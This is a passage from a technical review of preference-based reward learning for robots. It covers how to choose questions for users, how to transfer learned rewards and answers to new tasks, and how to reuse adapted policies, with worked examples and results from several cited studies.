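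Better predictions did not always lead to better behaviour. For the new users on the reaching task, the anonymous version of P3L predicted 94% of choices, but its policies scored only 22.7 on the user's true reward, compared with 19.6 for VPL. The version given the annotators' identities scored 32.6.

A user can appear to match one of ANOLE's codes even if none of them suits, as with PREC's groups. With ANOLE's settings, the 18 candidate codes start with a total volume of 1,008. If every question split the volume as evenly as possible, 1,008 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten answers would leave exactly one candidate with two mismatches or fewer. Someone answering by coin toss would therefore appear to match a candidate 98% of the time. To check the match, the robot would have to ask more questions after choosing a code. If it asked five, a code that suits the user should predict four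 or five answers correctly, whereas one that matched by luck would get two or three right on average.

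## Choosing questions for their effect on behaviour

Information gain counts everything the robot learns about the reward equally, even if the robot would do the same thing whatever the user answered. If a user will answer only ten questions, few of them should be ones that can't change the robot's behaviour.

### When an answer changes nothing

Suppose the robot knows that the user wants the mug kept away from the laptop, but not how much they mind waiting. They may be the careful user from earlier, who loses 0.4 points per second, or a patient user who values clearance just as much but doesn't care about time. The robot could ask them to choose between the direct path (4 seconds, 10 cm) and a slow detour (15 seconds, 32 cm). The careful user picks the direct path 90% of the time, and the patient user picks it 10% of the time. The information gain is 0.53 bits, as high as for any question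 so far.

But the wide path takes 6 seconds and stays 40 cm away, which makes it the best of the three for both users. The robot should take it whatever the user says, so the answer wouldn't help it choose a path.

The value of information measures how much better the robot can expect to do after hearing the answer:

value of information = Σ P(q) max E[R(ξ) | q] − max E[R(ξ)]

Each maximum is over the trajectories ξ the robot could choose. The first term is the expected reward of the best choice after each answer q, averaged over the answers. The second is the expected reward of the best choice now.

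Now suppose the user is equally likely to be hurried or careful. The direct path has an expected reward of −1.3 and the wide path −0.7, so without asking, the robot would take the wide path. It first asks about the fast and slow paths from the earlier example, which also gains 0.53 bits. If the user picks the fast path, the robot's best choice is the direct path, with an expected reward of −1.86. If the user picks the slow path, the best choice is the wide path, with an expected reward of 1.14. The average is −0.36, so asking raises the expected reward by 0.34 points.

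Looking only one question ahead can undervalue a question. If the robot is 90% sure that the user is careful, one "fast" answer lowers that to 50%, and the wide path is still the better choice, so the question's value is 0. But two "fast" answers in a row would make the robot switch paths, so asking twice is worth about 0.06 points.

### Asking during the task

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, use the value of information to decide when to interrupt the user as well as what to ask. Their robot asks about single actions while it works, such as whether a car should slow down or change lanes. In pretraining, it learns a function Q(s, a; ω), the total future reward for a user with preferences ω if the robot takes action a in situation s and then acts ideally for that user. At each moment, the robot does the following:

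1. It considers pairs of actions and works out how each possible answer would change its belief about ω.
2. It finds the action with the highest average Q under each updated belief, and calculates the question's value with the formula above, using Q in place of R.
3. It asks the most valuable question if that value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise just acts.

The formula printed in the paper picks the best action separately for each possible user before averaging. This would give every question a value of zero, because the updated beliefs, averaged over the possible answers, equal the original belief. The paper's verbal description matches the version given here.

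The calculation assumes that the robot will know the user's preferences perfectly after the current action, which is too optimistic, and that the robot will never ask another question, which is too pessimistic. Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors may partly cancel out, but they leave a proof to future work.

In a test of the method, 22 people each answered questions from a simulated car on a busy highway. Under one alternative method, the car asked whenever it was very uncertain about the value of its best action, and under another it asked at random moments. The last two rows of the table are ratings out of 7.

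| Measure | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| Asked at important moments | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Drove the way I wanted | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The ratings were significantly better than those for random timing on all five survey questions, but significantly better than those for the uncertainty method only on asking at important moments. Both alternatives asked about the two actions that the car currently ranked highest, so the study mainly tests when to ask. It doesn't compare the value of information with information gain.

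In a simulated grid of rooms and walls, a robot did worse when it asked questions under uncertainty than when it asked at random. The robot was often unsure where its goal was, but Myers and colleagues suggest that it asked many of its questions when the answer mattered little.

Single actions are harder to judge for a robot arm than for a car, since few people could say which of two tiny joint movements they prefer. The method also needs a Q function for each possible user, which a diffusion policy trained by imitation doesn't have. A robot with such a policy could still apply the idea to whole rollouts. With 40 rollouts, 780 pairs and 100 samples of the user's weights, choosing each question would take about 6 million reward calculations, which a computer can do quickly. But this would only measure how much an answer helps the robot choose among those 40 rollouts, not how much it would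 help retrain the policy.

### Learning the reward up to behavioural equivalence

Two rewards are behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour by some chosen standard, such as the same best path or the same ranking of all paths. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, choose questions that make the remaining candidate rewards as alike as possible in this sense:

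score(Q) = Σ P(q) E[ f(ω, ω′) | q ]

Here ω and ω′ are two independent draws from the robot's belief after answer q, and f measures how similarly the robot would behave under the two rewards. Ellis and colleagues rearrange the formula so that the robot can score every question with samples from its current belief, without drawing new samples for each possible answer.

Suppose the user is equally likely to be hurried, careful or patient, and the arm will eventually take either the direct path or the wide one. Let f be 0 if two independent draws of the user's type favour the same path and −1 if they favour different paths. Before any question is asked, the two draws favour different paths 44% of the time.

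| Question | Information gain | Disagreement after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, or slow detour | 0.59 bits | 34% |
| Fast and close, or slow and wide | 0.57 bits | 13% |

Information gain is slightly higher for the first question, partly because that question separates careful users from patient ones. The new score is clearly higher for the second question, which separates the hurried user from the two who want the wide path.

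Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. The first checks whether two rewards predict the same answers to a set of questions, and the second checks whether they give similar choice probabilities over a set of trajectories. The third uses EPIC, an existing distance between rewards that ignores certain changes with no effect on the best policy.

In one experiment, a simulated arm had to learn where to hold a spoon for a person. The robot asked its questions using one model of arm, and the researchers tested the learned reward on another. All three versions of the method beat information gain on all three measures of similarity to the true reward. Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% across their experiments, which also included an artificial problem with 15 features and a test on written comments.

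Programs answered all the questions, and the researchers measured how similar the rewards were, not how well a robot behaved. Their method also used examples from the setting where the reward would be used, which information gain does not take into account, so the advantage could be smaller for a robot that asks about the same task it will perform. They didn't compare either method with random questions.

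In an earlier method, published by Wilde and colleagues in 2020, the user compares the best trajectories for two plausible rewards. The method selects the pair of rewards for which mistaking one for the other would most worsen the robot's behaviour. It would never choose a question to distinguish the careful user from the patient one, because both have the same best path. Ellis and colleagues point out that the method needs an efficient way to find the best trajectory for any reward. That can be hard, but it is easy if the robot only has to pick from 40 recorded rollouts.

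### Showing users better options as the robot learns

Questions also affect how the user sees the robot. Dennler and colleagues argue that choosing questions by information gain can hide the robot's progress, because the options shown to the user don't improve. To explain this, they treat each trajectory's features as a point in a ball of radius 1, and the reward as linear. If the user's weights point north, the best trajectory is at the north pole, with a reward of 1, and the worst is at the south pole, with a reward of −1.

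As in the earlier example with tied options, information gain eventually becomes highest for pairs of trajectories that the robot scores equally but that are far apart. The two trajectories in such a pair lie at the same height in the ball, and they can be farthest apart at the equator, where the ball is widest. The robot therefore keeps showing trajectories with a reward near 0, even though it could now show some with a reward near 1.

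This depends on whether the available trajectories surround the centre of the ball. If a pretrained policy produced only motions that the user liked, even tied options could be good. But in four simulated tests with recorded behaviour, the options chosen for their information gain still had an average reward of about 0.01 or less.

Dennler and colleagues combine the search for informative questions with a search for better behaviour in a method called CMA-ES-IG. Each round has four steps:

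1. The robot draws many points from a bell curve over the trajectory features.
2. It groups them into a few clusters and shows the user the trajectory at the centre of each.
3. The user ranks these trajectories, and the robot updates its estimate of the reward.
4. The robot moves the bell curve towards the trajectories that the user ranked highly and adjusts its spread.

CMA-ES-IG uses the second step as a substitute for calculating information gain. Trajectories from different clusters tend to look different, so users can rank them more reliably. In the same four tests, the options CMA-ES-IG showed had an average reward of 0.47 to 0.66.

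Offering users better options can make the estimates of their preferences somewhat less accurate. The table shows how closely the estimated weights matched the direction of a simulated user's true weights, averaged over 30 rounds of ranking. A perfect match scores 1.

| Number of features | CMA-ES-IG | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

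Information gain learned the weights better than CMA-ES-IG when there were few features, but did worse when there were many. With 32 features, it also took 6.3 seconds to generate a question, compared with 5 milliseconds for CMA-ES-IG.

In a user study, 14 people ranked three trajectories at a time to teach a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and a small table-top robot to make happy, sad and angry gestures. They rated CMA-ES-IG at 5.18 and information gain at 4.48 for how much the robot adapted to them, on a scale from 0 to 8. They also preferred CMA-ES-IG overall, giving it an average rank of 1.48 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), compared with 0.89 for ordinary CMA-ES, which skips the clustering, and 0.63 for information gain. Ease-of-use ratings did not differ significantly between CMA-ES-IG and information gain.

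The participants could press a button at any time to see the robot's current best guess, so they didn't have to judge its progress from the questions alone. But the researchers pooled the arm and gesture results because the sample was small, and they measured only people's opinions. The study therefore shows that people liked being asked in this way, but it doesn't show that the arm handed over the cup better as a result.

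### When the robot can't predict the outcome

Before it moves, a robot can calculate how close a path comes to a laptop, but how tiring a powered leg brace will be for a particular person is unknown until that person has walked in it. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) addresses this with a method called SFIHILO, which learns one model that predicts outcomes from the robot's settings and another that predicts how much the user likes those outcomes.

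Each trial uses one new setting, and the user compares it with the previous one. To choose the new setting, SFIHILO first identifies other settings that it cannot confidently rank above or below the current one in the user's preferences. For each candidate trial, it then simulates the possible outcomes and answers, updates both models for each, and calculates how much uncertainty would remain about those settings. It chooses the trial that is expected to reduce this uncertainty most.

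Park and Collins tested the method on 30 simulated users who cared about eight outcomes. They counted the questions needed to predict the users' preferences with 10% error.

| How the robot chose its questions | Questions needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 32 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 19 hours |
| SFIHILO | 413 | 14 hours |

Even 14 hours is too long for most users, but much of that time was spent distinguishing outcomes that were almost equally good. For pairs with a clearer difference, SFIHILO reached the same error rate after about 50 questions.

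Information gain did worse than random questions when the number of outcomes was highest and on the pairs that were easiest to tell apart. Park and Collins suggest that in large spaces it may select for disagreements in regions where the model has little data and its predictions are mostly guesses. Information gain also produced less accurate predictions of outcomes.

Better predictions didn't always lead to better behaviour. When the robot could use any setting, SFIHILO's final choices were about as good as those from information gain. SFIHILO did better when the researchers restricted some settings after learning, as new hardware or safety rules might. No human has tested the method yet.

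### Asking about what demonstrations missed

A user may have already shown the robot how to carry the mug, but focused on the laptop and forgotten about a person sitting nearby. Ordinary information gain starts from what the robot inferred from those demonstrations. If the robot wrongly inferred that the user doesn't care about the person, it has to use questions to correct that mistake.

*Asking Smarter Questions* corrects the starting belief instead. An existing method checks the demonstrations for features the user controlled poorly, and a language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-controlled features, discards what it learned about the poorly controlled ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Information gain then favours questions about the poorly controlled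 features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is there.

In simulation, the corrected belief led to trajectories with 13.0% more reward than the ordinary belief did after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. Mistakes in the first step reduce the benefit, because the robot discards good information if it wrongly classifies a feature as neglected.

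The robot can also tell the user which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 people, the corrected belief and this explanation each improved the learned reward after ten questions, and the two together worked best. Explanations also lowered participants' workload ratings from about 25 to 17 out of 100. However, the researchers gave the system the true list of neglected features and told participants what the robot should care about, so the results may be better than they would be in a home.

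Focusing on one feature for too long can hurt performance. In simulations with a single neglected feature, performance with explanations rose at first and then fell. The robot can't learn from answers about the laptop alone how to balance it against keeping the mug upright. The researchers suggest broadening the user's attention as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

### Avoiding pairs that people can't judge

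A question is useful only if the user can answer it. In *DAPPER*, five people compared 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot and were asked which video in each pair was closer to a reference video. When the two were almost equally close, people said in about 60% of cases that they couldn't decide. When the difference was large enough, everyone could decide.

*DAPPER* trains a network on people's "can't decide" answers to predict which pairs of behaviours they can judge. It then rewards each new policy both for satisfying people's preferences and for behaving in ways they could easily compare with earlier policies. In the hardest simulated setting, a version without the reward for easy comparison needed more than three times as many questions.

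The network also helps choose which earlier policy to show, but this has almost no effect at the published setting. The probability of choosing a policy is proportional to exp(0.001 × D), where D is the predicted chance that people can judge the pair. The easiest pair is therefore at most 0.1% more likely to appear than the hardest. The benefit must come almost entirely from training policies that differ clearly.

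*DAPPER* is a poor fit for a pretrained robot because it trains a new policy from scratch after every ten questions, which takes 12 to 13 minutes in simulation, and it still needs hundreds of answers. But a robot could use the same kind of network to filter pairs of rollouts from an existing policy.

### Do chosen questions beat random ones?

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, wrote, citing two earlier studies, that methods for choosing questions were not significantly more efficient in practice than asking random ones. They proposed pretraining the reward model on other tasks instead. However, they were criticising methods with simple or linear reward models, and their own algorithm still chose questions by ensemble disagreement.

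This looks too strong as a general claim. SFIHILO needed fewer than half as many questions as random selection, and Poddar and colleagues also found that choosing the questions could at least halve the number needed. In the driving study, when questions were timed by the value of information rather than at random, real people answered slightly fewer of them and got a car that drove more as they wanted.

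But Hejna and Sadigh's doubt has some support for ordinary information gain. It did poorly in some of Park and Collins's tests, and it showed little advantage on a real arm in *Asking Smarter Questions*. After ten simulated answers, the arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, both information gain and random questions led to paths that passed too close to it. The corrected belief led to paths that kept the knife further away.

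One difference between these results is how often a random pair is useful. In the kitchen, the recorded paths varied widely in where the knife pointed, so many of the pairs could teach the robot about the knife's direction. When the demonstrations had neglected that direction, random questions worked about as well as chosen ones. Fewer paths stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, and fewer pairs could teach the robot to balance the two.

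The same applies to a pretrained policy's rollouts. If 8 of 40 rollouts take the wide path and the rest take the direct one, a third of all pairs compare the two paths, and ten random questions will almost certainly include one of those pairs. If only one rollout takes the wide path, 5% of pairs compare the two, and ten random questions have a 60% chance of including none of those pairs. A robot that chooses its questions could start with one of them.

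In most of these simulations, the answers also came from a program that followed the same kind of choice model the robot used to select its questions. Real users get tired, overlook things and change their minds, so a question that should be informative may not be. None of these studies compared chosen pairs with random ones when people adapted a pretrained robot arm. Until one does, the case for choosing questions is strongest when the policy rarely produces the behaviour the user wants, since random pairs would seldom include it.

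## Reusing a learned reward on another task

Someone who has taught a robot arm to keep a mug of coffee away from a laptop might next want the arm to wipe the same table. The robot could reuse the feature weights it learned, if the same features describe both tasks. It could also keep only the features and learn new weights, or train the old reward model further. Finally, it could reuse the user's answers, if it can work out which wiping motions correspond to which ways of carrying the mug.

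Reusing the weights takes the least work. The careful user's reward from earlier subtracts 0.4 points per second and adds one point for every 10 cm of clearance. A quick wipe that takes 10 seconds and comes within 5 cm of the laptop scores −3.5, and a wider one that takes 12 seconds and stays 20 cm away scores −2.8. The arm would therefore choose the wider wipe without asking the user anything. But the user may have wanted the clearance only because they were worried about spilling coffee, which isn't a risk with a dry cloth.

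### Features that always change together

Reused weights can also mislead because the robot never learned the right ones. Suppose a path scores 1 for speed if it is fast and 1 for closeness if it passes near the laptop, and 0 otherwise. On the first task, the shortest route runs past the laptop, so the fast paths are always the close ones. The user picks them over slow, distant paths 88% of the time, which may be because they are in a hurry or because they want the arm to stay at the laptop's end of the table. On the second task, the fast path is the distant one, so the robot can't tell from the earlier choices which path the user would prefer.

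| Weights (speed, closeness) | First task: chance of picking fast and close over slow and distant | Second task: chance of picking fast and distant over slow and close |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

All three sets of weights fit the first task equally well, as does any pair that adds up to 2, such as (5, −3), so more answers on that task wouldn't show which pair is right. Gradient descent from zero would lead to (1, 1), because the two features always differ by the same amount between paths and their weights therefore change equally. On the second task, the robot would then rate both paths equally, even if the user clearly preferred one.

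Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that irrelevant features, errors in the answers and an incomplete view of the scene could all make it worse. Policies trained on the faulty rewards tended to move into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low. A similar error occurs without human answers. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so a program can learn to run right rather than to collect the coin.

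One remedy is to ask users for their reasons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on choices that came with a short explanation, such as "because it avoids collisions". A frozen language model turns the explanation into a vector. A second network turns each trajectory into a vector of the same length, which the system splits into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder. For example, if the trajectory's vector is (3, 4) and the reason's is (1, 0), the two parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). The reward model is trained to explain the user's choice using the part along the reason and discouraged from using the remainder.

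In one test with a simulated arm, large objects were one colour and small ones another until the researchers swapped the colours. In another, they trained on three manipulation tasks and tested on a fourth without collecting new answers. The method predicted choices up to 1.5 times as accurately as the alternatives after such changes, and its policies did up to twice as well on new tasks. But it weights each reason in proportion to the similarity between the language model's embeddings of the reason and of the new task's description. A preference that has little to do with the task, such as keeping away from a laptop while wiping a table, might therefore get little weight.

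If the user won't answer more questions, the robot can still be cautious. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the behaviour with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit the user's answers. Suppose the three sets of weights in the table are the only candidates, and the second task also allows a compromise path that scores 0.6 on both features. The fast and slow paths could each be 2 points worse than the best option, but the compromise is at most 0.8 points worse, so the robot should take it. On the first task, the worst-case loss is 0 because all three candidates favour the same path. The 0.8 therefore measures how much the user's answers leave open about the second task in particular. The algorithm that Lazzati and Metelli analyse solves only the narrower problem of estimating how strongly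 a user prefers one policy to another.

### Rewards away from the data

A neural reward model can also fail on a new task because the robot goes where the model has no data. Chen and colleagues saw this in the Push-T experiment, in which FDPP learned to keep a tool out of one corner. The learned reward was low in that corner and high on the other side, but it stayed near zero wherever the sampled runs had not gone.

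Such a zero is probably left over from the network's initialization and is not evidence of what the user wants. Comparisons also can't determine where zero should be. If a new task took the tool into an unsampled area, the reward would give the policy almost no guidance there. The policy might even steer the tool into that area if the only familiar route went through the forbidden corner, because the unsampled area's near-zero score would be higher than the corner's learned score.

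Scores near zero are also fairly harmless errors. Another network might give high scores to places absent from its training data, and reinforcement learning would then train the policy to reach them, as in the failures that Tien and colleagues described.

### A reward model that adapts quickly

Hejna and Sadigh proposed in 2022 to reuse the reward model as a starting point. They used an existing technique called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for parameters ψ that a few answers can turn into a good reward for any of the training tasks. For each task i, with labelled pairs D_i, an inner update makes a temporary copy and fits it to that task:

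ψ_i = ψ − α ∇L(ψ, D_i)

An outer update then improves the starting point:

new ψ = ψ − β ∇ Σ L(ψ_i, D_i)

Here L is the usual cross-entropy loss, α and β are step sizes, and the sum runs over the tasks. The outer update uses the loss after the inner step, so the initial reward may be poor for every task, as long as a small amount of training on a task makes it good for that task.

On a new task, the robot alternates between practising and asking a batch of questions. After each batch, it resets the reward model to the pretrained weights ψ and refits it to every answer so far. MAML chooses ψ so that the model can adapt from it in a few training steps, and training from other weights would lose that benefit. Without the reset, the robot did worse, though usually still better than with no pretraining.

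Pretraining used ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 25 variations of each and 6,000 comparisons per variation. A program answered all 1.5 million comparisons, which would take a person at least 1,250 hours at 3 to 5 seconds each.

The researchers then tested the method on six tasks that were not in the pretraining data. They allowed 200 answers for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into place. PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns each reward from scratch, was allowed 20 times as many. The robot still succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks. On every task except pressing the button, it eventually did as well as a robot trained on the true reward. When PEBBLE was limited to the same number of answers as the new method, it did not learn a useful policy.

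One person who knew the method well also trained policies for four simulated tasks, answering 36 to 100 questions for each. This took 22 minutes to an hour per task, including the robot's practice time. The person could skip questions that were too hard, because choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement often produced two clips that looked identical. Pretraining generally helped, but it had a drawback when the task was to close a door. The simplest solution was to slam the arm into the door, but the pretrained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, an unnecessary step carried over from other tasks.

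In another test, four people each trained two policies to move a simulated two-jointed arm to a target, one with the pretrained reward and one with PEBBLE. They answered 48 questions for each policy, and all four got better results with the pretrained reward. Performance began to fall when less than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true goal.

In the real-robot tests, a Franka arm had to reach a target point or push a block to it. The researchers trained the policies in simulation and measured how far from the target the real arm or block ended up.

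| Task | Pretrained reward | PEBBLE | Distance that counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Push, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm | 5 cm |
| Push, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm | 5 cm |

The pretrained reward was better each time, but none of its averages met the researchers' standard for success. Every policy did better on the second push goal than on the first, probably because the cameras located the block more accurately on that side of the table.

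As in most of ANOLE's experiments, a "task" here is a new goal rather than a new user preference. The people who answered the questions all knew the goal, and the researchers could mark their answers right or wrong. In the test closest to a user preference, a simulated robot had to run at 1.5 metres per second after pretraining on ten other speeds. ANOLE needed about 100 answers, while PEBBLE fell far short with 1,000.

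The method also speeds up only reward learning. The robot still trains a new policy from scratch for each task, which took 500,000 simulated steps in the running test. A robot with a pretrained policy could start from that policy instead, but it would then need a method like FDPP to optimise the new reward.

### Carrying over the answers

To reuse the answers themselves, a robot has to decide which motions on the new task correspond to the ones the user compared. Liu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *PEARL*, which is unrelated to the method of that name in ANOLE's experiments, did this with optimal transport. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to assign one set of items to another. PEARL uses a version called Gromov–Wasserstein, which compares only the distances within each set:

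minimise Σ |d(x_i, x_i′) − d(y_j, y_j′)|² T_ij T_i′j′

Here the x are trajectories from the old task, the y are trajectories from the new one, d is the distance between two trajectories on the same task, and T_ij is how strongly x_i matches y_j. Suppose three ways of carrying a mug take 4, 5 and 8 seconds, and three ways of wiping a table take 10, 11 and 14 seconds. The gaps between the times are the same in both sets, so the formula matches the quickest carry to the quickest wipe, the middle one to the middle one, and the slowest to the slowest. If the user preferred the 4-second carry to the 8-second one, the robot infers they would prefer the 10-second wipe to the 14-second one.

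Distances alone don't always determine the direction of the match. If the carries took 4, 6 and 8 seconds and the wipes took 10, 12 and 14, matching the quickest carry to the slowest wipe would fit as well as matching it to the quickest, but would reverse every inferred preference.

PEARL measures distance on raw states and actions, which may have little in common across tasks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, match behaviour in a learned space instead. Before the new task arrives, three networks train together on labelled pairs from the old tasks:

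- A trajectory encoder turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. It has a separate input layer for each task, so the tasks can have different numbers of measurements and controls.
- A preference encoder compresses the difference between the two trajectories in a pair into a code. Its training encourages codes from every task to have the same average and spread, and to predict which trajectory the user chose.
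- A reward model learns to score the encoded trajectories.

On the new task, the robot starts with the old encoder and reward model and trains by reinforcement learning. It encodes pairs of its own attempts and matches them to pairs from the old task by optimal transport. It then labels each new pair by a vote of the old pairs' labels, giving closer matches more weight.

Each inferred label gets a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the winning label's share of the vote times exp(−D/D₀). D is the error when the system tries to rebuild the new pair from its code, and D₀ is the average error on old pairs. If 70% of the vote goes to one trajectory and the error is average, the weight is 0.7 × 0.37, or 0.26. If the error is twice the average, the weight drops to 0.09, so unfamiliar pairs have little influence.

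Wang and colleagues collected 100 human labels for each old task and none for the new one. They usually transferred from two or three old tasks to each new one. On simulated manipulation and walking tasks, PrefO2O beat the other transfer methods and matched or exceeded policies trained on the true reward. A single old task often worked nearly as well as several, but the results depended on which one they chose. When the old and new tasks used different robot bodies, performance dropped by 5 to 15 percentage points.

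Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Hejna and Sadigh's method did badly here, but it was pretrained on 300 labels instead of 1.5 million. Another method used GPT-4o, now far behind the best models, to label the robot's attempts from images. Wang and colleagues report that the accuracy of its labels collapsed when the old tasks came from a different robot, which is hard to explain because the GPT-4o method does not use old tasks.

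They also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real arm, which stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and put an object in a container in 6 of 10. PEARL's success counts were 2 and 1, respectively.

All the manipulation results measure task success. When Wang and colleagues examined the learned codes, the direction that separated chosen from rejected trajectories corresponded most strongly to getting closer to the object, then to taking a direct path, and least to moving smoothly. Nearly every user would want the arm to get closer to the object it has to grasp. The experiments therefore show that a general sense of what makes a good attempt can carry over between tasks, but not that one user's wish for a detour would. A learned preference for direct paths could even work against that wish.

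### Asking about scenes that don't exist yet

CRED is meant to keep a robot from confusing features while it is still learning their weights. It varies both the scene and the trajectories in its questions. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) introduced the method, and *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a robot arm and tested it with people.

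In the example with three candidate weights, every question on the first task has an information gain of 0, because fast paths are always close. If the robot instead shows the user a simulated scene where the fast path is the distant one, the question gains 0.32 bits. To find such questions, CRED does the following:

1. It proposes a scene, such as a new arrangement of objects on a table.
2. It samples possible weights from its belief about the user and keeps a few that differ widely.
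3. It works out the best trajectory in that scene for each of those weights.
4. It finds the pair of these trajectories with the highest information gain.
5. It repeats this for other scenes, using Bayesian optimisation to guess which scenes will do better, and shows the user the best pair overall.

The 2025 experiments tested whether the learned weights still worked in new scenes. In one, simulated users taught a robot to weigh different kinds of terrain on one grid map, and the robot then planned routes on three others. With CRED, its routes scored 0.7% below the best possible, compared with 4.4% below for the next best method. On real street maps, the shortfalls were 0.01% and 0.33%.

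The 2026 experiments measured the correlation between the learned reward and the true one, where 1 is perfect. CRED reached 0.998 for landing a simulated spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee over a cluttered table and 0.906 for delivering food through streets. Choosing the scenes at random usually did worse, but in the street task, random paths in random scenes did about as well as CRED, perhaps because the paths didn't have to reach the destination and so varied more.

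In one study, 25 people each answered six questions per method and task. The median correlation on the table task was 0.97 with CRED and 0.75 with random paths in random scenes, but this difference was not statistically significant. On the street task, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57, a significant difference. Participants also found CRED's questions easier. However, the researchers had told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the arm away from electronics, and they measured the learned reward rather than the robot's behaviour.

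CRED needs a simulator in which it can rearrange the scene and find the best trajectory for any reward weights. That takes a lot of computation, and a pretrained diffusion policy can't plan for arbitrary weights. The robot could still run such a policy in several simulated scenes and pick the most informative pair of rollouts.

### What has to stay the same

Each method needs something to stay the same between the old task and the new one.

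| Method | What carries over | What it assumes | Answers needed on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | Feature weights | The designer knows the right features, and the user weighs them the same way in every scene | None |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Starting point for the reward model | Same measurements and controls, and a new task similar to those in pretraining | 36 to 2,500 |
| PEARL | Answers | Same controls, and trajectories that vary in similar ways | None |
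| PrefO2O | Answers, encoder and reward model | Related tasks that share the qualities users care about | None |

None of these methods requires the dynamics (how the world responds to the robot's actions) to stay the same, whereas ANOLE assumed that they did. But a reward that is right under the old dynamics can, under the new ones, be applied in situations where it has no data. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better than adaptation if the new task is different enough. PrefO2O has a similar limit, since the old answers contain no information about a quality that never varied in them.

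CRED's assumptions are the closest to what a user adapting a household robot would need, because the weights describe how the user wants something done. They are also the hardest to check without asking the user. A robot could test them with a few comparisons on the new task before relying on the old weights. If the careful user's weights are still right, they should predict about 70% of choices when the two options differ by 0.85 points and 90% when they differ by 2.2. A much lower rate would suggest that the user wants something different when the arm is holding a cloth.

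## Reusing an adapted policy on another task

A robot could carry over the adapted policy itself instead of a reward. An arm that has learned to keep its distance from a laptop while moving a mug might also do so when wiping the table, without a reward model or further questions to the user. Most of the evidence on this comes from policies that receive the preference as a written instruction and learn it from demonstrations, so it bears only indirectly on policies that adapt through learned rewards or queries.

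### New layouts and new tasks

The LIBERO-PeRM benchmark from Li and colleagues tests whether a policy follows a stated preference where it hasn't practised it. It has 312 simulated tasks, each of which combines an instruction and a layout of objects with a preference, or with none for comparison. The 37 individual preferences are of three kinds:

- Eight concern motion, such as moving faster, carrying things higher or keeping away from the stove.
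- Fourteen concern skill, such as picking up a mug by its handle or pushing an object instead of lifting it.
- Fifteen come from a user's profile, such as liking red objects or dairy products, and affect which object the robot should choose.

A program checks motion preferences by measuring quantities such as speed or distance from the stove along the trajectory. For skill preferences, it checks key points of the motion, using a vision-language model to inspect the images. For profiles, it checks which objects the robot handled. These checks set the satisfaction label described earlier, which counts only for successful runs.

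Before any preference training, the VLA π0.5 completed 97.5% of runs with motion preferences but scored 24.4% on satisfaction. Since 24.4% is a quarter of 97.5%, the successful runs had an average label of 1/4, and probably all of them got that label. The score doesn't mean that π0.5 did what the user wanted a quarter of the time. Skill preferences showed the same pattern, with 100% success and 25% satisfaction.

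Li and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations that followed the preferences. The table shows satisfaction scores for the same tasks and preferences in layouts from the training data and in new layouts.

| Kind of preference | Before training | Fine-tuned, seen layouts | Fine-tuned, unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 24.4% | 85.4% | 43.4% |
| Skill | 25.0% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
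| All | 37.9% | 82.5% | 28.4% |

The overall score before training is higher than all three scores listed above it, which is impossible for an average, so the separate scores are safer to rely on.

The drop on unseen layouts came mostly from failed tasks. Success fell from 85.0% to 37.5%, while the average label of a successful run fell only from 0.97 to 0.76. When the arm completed the task in a new layout, it usually did so in roughly the right way. Without a matching score for π0.5 before preference training, it is unclear whether the fine-tuning damaged its ability to handle these layouts or they were already hard for it.

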